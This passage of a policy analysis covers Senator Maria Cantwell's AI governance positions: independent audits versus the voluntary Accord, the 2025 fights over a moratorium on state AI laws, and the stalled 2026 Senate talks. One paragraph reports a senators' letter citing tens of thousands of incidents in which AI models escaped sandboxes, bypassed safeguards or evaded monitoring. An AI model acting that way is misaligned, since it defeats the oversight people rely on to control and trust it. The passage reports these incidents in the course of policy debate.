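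Cantwell and the White House both want independent audits. Her July attack on self-certification applies fairly well to the Accord's internal controls, but less well to an outside auditor. They differ over who sets the standard and what happens when a model fails. Under her plan, federal experts would write the standard, and a company would have to delay releasing a model that failed. The Accord is only "morally binding", so a signatory could release a model its auditor had criticized and risk mainly damage to its reputation and the administration's displeasure.

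The Accord is much faster than legislation. The companies have already signed it, and some could be under audit before Cantwell has a bill to introduce.

How much the audits find will depend on what the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. It also recommends assessing the whole company, which would let auditors examine internal testing. A statute could require companies to grant that access, which under a voluntary pact depends on their consent.

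Cantwell has also pressed the administration to do more with the powers it has. On October 13 she and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force on AI. In the letter, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for NIST and the center to speed up work on safety standards. They wanted the center to have enough money and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also wanted the center and the national laboratories to be able to test those models independently, with qualified outside testers adding to the government's work. They made the request a day after reports that the White House would take three of the center's senior officials.

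The two senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped sandboxes, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. That count includes minor surprises as well as an attack on another company, so it is better evidence of the need to sort and investigate such incidents than of how many were dangerous. Rounds's signature suggests some Republican support for a stronger testing center, though the letter does not commit him to required audits.

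### Criticism of the safety rules

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy group, responded to the framework within two days. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) accepted that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state laws. He was warmer about the White House's approach the following week. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called that path to self-regulation a positive step in many ways, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His view shows that someone can support a federal AI law without supporting a federal check on each release.

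In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar plan, with a mandatory evaluation by the center before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the center could not block a release under that plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The strength of the check would therefore depend on the center's capacity. Cantwell's version avoids this loophole by making developers wait for the evaluation, but a shortage of qualified testers would then delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Her request for a larger budget for the center partly addresses the shortage, although Congress would have to provide the money.

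The institute also objected to vague terms. It noted that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Cantwell's incident reports could have the same problem. Too broad a definition would bring the government thousands of trivial reports, while too narrow a one would let companies leave out the early signs of a serious failure.

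*The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment in the most serious cases. Cantwell's rule that covered models should pass an audit before deployment would need such a procedure, including a way for developers to challenge findings they think are wrong.

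Cruz's 2024 warning about regulatory capture also applies more strongly to this framework than to Cantwell's voluntary bill, because a large developer can pay for repeated audits more easily than a new competitor can. Cantwell's promise of "proportionate" safeguards might protect smaller companies, depending on where Congress sets the threshold. Cruz has since said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, so he may object less to outside checks than to federal officials writing the standards. The committee aide told Roll Call that Cantwell's side intends to develop bipartisan legislation and expects to work out enforcement with whoever joins.

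## Her position on federal preemption of state AI laws

Any federal law on frontier AI will also have to settle what happens to existing state AI laws. In 2025 Cantwell fought two attempts in Congress to preempt state laws, meaning to override them with federal law. She also wants a national standard but has left open how much state law it should replace.

### How the 2025 moratorium would have worked

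In the spring of 2025 Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into their budget reconciliation bill. Democrats could not filibuster the bill because the Senate can pass reconciliation bills by simple majority. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* quotes the original wording, under which, for ten years, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

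Reconciliation provisions have to affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws hardly does. The Senate version therefore tied the moratorium to broadband money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) gives states $42 billion to extend internet service, and a state that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Later drafts attached the condition to $500 million in new funds, but Cantwell said the whole $42 billion was still at risk.

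Cantwell objected to the gap the moratorium would leave. In June 2025 she said that 24 states had passed AI laws the year before "to fill the gap while we are waiting for federal action", The Spokesman-Review reported. She also objected to the timing, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had just issued guidance that delayed the states' broadband projects. She called the guidance and the moratorium together a "one-two punch".

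Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had co-sponsored Cantwell's bill on the AI Safety Institute, opposed the ten-year version too. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the term to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety and the protection of a person's voice or likeness. An exempt law still had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

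Cantwell thought the burden test would leave little of the exemption. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* argues that parents, school districts and states suing social media companies would have to prove that the laws they relied on did not burden the companies' algorithms too much. She called the amendment "Section 230 on steroids", after the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

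Her other complaint was about Lutnick. The amendment formally let a state turn down the $500 million and keep its laws. But Lutnick had to approve each state's broadband plan, and Cantwell expected him to withhold approval until the state accepted the new money and its condition. The amendment did not tell him to do this, so she was predicting how he would use his power. He had already revoked approvals for BEAD spending on anything other than building networks, which made her prediction more plausible.

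### A Washington State law under each version

One of the laws on Cantwell's list came from her own state, Washington. Since 2023, candidates there have been able to sue the sponsor of a message that uses AI to alter their appearance, speech or conduct, unless the message discloses the manipulation. They can seek damages or a court order.

Under the original ban, the sponsor would have argued, probably successfully, that the law regulates AI and that no court could enforce it before 2035. Cantwell's office noted that the ban would block enforcement of election deepfake laws without criminal penalties, and this law provides only for civil suits. The candidate could still have sued for defamation, which is hard for a public figure to win.

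Under the version tied to broadband money, the suit could have gone ahead if Washington state had refused the federal funds. If the state had accepted them, the candidate would have been in the same position as under the ban.

The Blackburn-Cruz text is harder to apply. The candidate could have pointed to the exemption for laws protecting a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". The sponsor could have replied that a law aimed at synthetic media is not generally applicable, and that compulsory disclosure is an undue burden. Cantwell's office listed the law among those states could not enforce, which goes further than the wording supports. But a court might well not have ruled until after the election, when an order to take the video down would have been of little use.

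Some of her other examples were weaker. Arkansas has banned automatically dialed telemarketing recordings since 1981, and her office said the compromise would override such laws because they treat machine callers differently from human ones. That would be true only if a court counted a decades-old dialing machine as artificial intelligence. Her point about privacy was stronger, because seventeen states let consumers opt out of automated profiling, including Tennessee and Texas, the home states of the two senators who wrote the compromise.

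### The vote of July 1, 2025

On June 18, before the compromise, Cantwell and Blackburn held an online discussion of the moratorium with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. When Blackburn reached the compromise with Cruz, Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Markey called the compromise "a wolf in sheep's clothing", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell's office also circulated objections from a coalition of more than 130 organizations in the committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

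The compromise failed within days. Blackburn and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, joined Cantwell and Markey in sponsoring the amendment, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 on July 1, as Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported.

Cantwell's office says she "led the fight", and she did organize much of the opposition. But Democrats had only 47 votes, so Blackburn's change of mind probably affected the result more. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision, but that margin overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision once the deal had failed.

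### The second attempt and the December order

Cruz returned to the subject in September 2025, but he did not say what a federal standard would contain, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). On November 18 Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", in a post quoted by the R Street Institute (2025), a policy group that favors limited regulation.

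Republicans then tried to add a moratorium to the annual defense act. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought the effort was unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the act without the moratorium. Cantwell was the lead Democratic negotiator on AI in both of the year's attempts and dealt with Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026).

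Trump turned to an executive order in December, directing officials to identify state AI laws they considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal funds from the states that had them, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. A day after he signed it, Cantwell said its "overly broad preemption" threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts for protecting residents from AI-powered fraud and deepfakes. The statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*.

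She used the word preemption loosely. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the state laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or a legislature repealed them. For the same reason, her claim that the order left consumers "without any protection" was too strong. But a state that depends on federal grants may still drop a law that it would probably have defended successfully in court. In that respect, the order resembled the broadband condition that the Senate had removed in July.

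### What she would accept

Her December statement also asked Congress to "pass a bipartisan national AI framework". In January 2026 she told Nextgov/FCW that a federal standard needed the "right balance" with state consumer laws. Todd Young, speaking at the same event, wanted one national standard but expected to make room for "narrow areas of state concern", such as deepfake laws.

In March the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Steptoe's *White House releases national AI policy framework* lists exceptions in the proposal for generally applicable laws, child safety, consumer protection, fraud, zoning for AI infrastructure and a state's own use of AI.

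Cantwell had met Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, several weeks earlier to discuss the administration's plans. Her response was friendlier than the one in December. She said the proposal "identifies key areas to address" and that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works", but she did not endorse any of its provisions. AI & Tech Brief treated her response as the first credible sign that the parties could negotiate, because an ordinary bill needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate.

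By September 2026 her position on preemption was clearer. She opposed it if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This implies that she might let a strong enough standard replace at least some state laws, but she doesn't name a law she would give up in any of these statements.

The framework she published in October doesn't make her position clear either, since none of its six principles deals with preemption. Roll Call's account of the plan mentions state governments only as recipients of federal help.

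The choice would matter most for laws on frontier models. Her plan for audits and incident reports overlaps heavily with the frontier safety laws in California and New York, so a federal statute could replace those laws without leaving an obvious gap. Her plan includes much less that could replace state rules on rent-setting software or election deepfakes. She could reasonably accept preemption of the frontier laws while opposing it for these other rules, though she has not said she would.

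A House draft from June 2026 divides state law in roughly this way. The proposal, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but keep laws on how people use them. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

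Even this narrower version would override a California law that makes developers describe their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Both were on the list of laws Cantwell defended in 2025. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. States may add stricter rules of their own under a federal floor but not under a ceiling, even if the federal rules turn out to be inadequate.

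### The case for overriding state law

Cruz argues that AI needs "one clear federal standard" because contradictory rules from every state and city would ensure failure. According to MeriTalk, he told a Washington audience in September 2025 that he supports states' rights, but that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce to prevent this kind of conflict. An AI model is a good example of interstate commerce, since a company normally offers the same model in all fifty states.

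In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*, Kratsios says a patchwork of state laws gives more power to large companies with "armies of lawyers". Young has argued that investors will stop putting money into AI if they cannot predict the rules.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute made the same argument, insisting that a law like Cantwell's must override state rules. He wrote that experience with other digital technologies had shown a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". If Congress added Cantwell's audits and left every state law in place, developers would have one more set of rules to follow, which would make the problem he describes slightly worse.

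Cantwell's main argument is that removing state laws before there is a good federal replacement leaves residents worse off, since states legislated because Congress did not. This argument is strong against the 2025 moratorium, which offered no replacement, but weaker against Londoño, who also wants a federal statute.

Others deny that the patchwork of state laws is much of a problem. The Fortune opinion piece *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that the states that have acted are increasingly setting national standards. California's law on frontier developers requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and a developer that meets those requirements has already done most of the work of complying in any state that copies them.

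This argument is more convincing for frontier models than for consumer products. Cantwell's own 2025 list included a New York proposal to make chatbots provide suicide hotline information, a Minnesota proposal to keep minors off companion chatbots, and a North Carolina bill creating a "duty of loyalty" to users. A company could obey all three, so they do not conflict in the way Cruz describes. But it would have to track each state's legislature and perhaps run its product differently from state to state, which costs a small company proportionally more.

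### The Senate talks of autumn 2026

The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 would have given Cantwell some of what she wanted. It would have required companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

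The bill briefly seemed nearly ready. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. Cantwell's committee would vote on the bill, but she had no part in the talks beyond some earlier feedback. She posted her concerns on X on September 9, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On September 15 she told the Senate that Congress needed "strong federal standards" with independent testing, and that her colleagues should stop saying "the industry can do what it wants".

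Trump was a larger obstacle than Cantwell. That week he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. When the talks stalled in late September, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. In October he still insisted that a federal standard must address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

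The talks have produced no public sign of a bill since the election, and Democrats have turned to the next Congress. A senator has proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has promised to advance bipartisan AI legislation, including mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies. He also wants a joint committee on AI (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

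Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a Trump veto to favor light regulation. The threat also gives Cantwell a reason to stay flexible on state law, because preemption is one of the few AI requests Trump has made of Congress that she could trade for binding standards.
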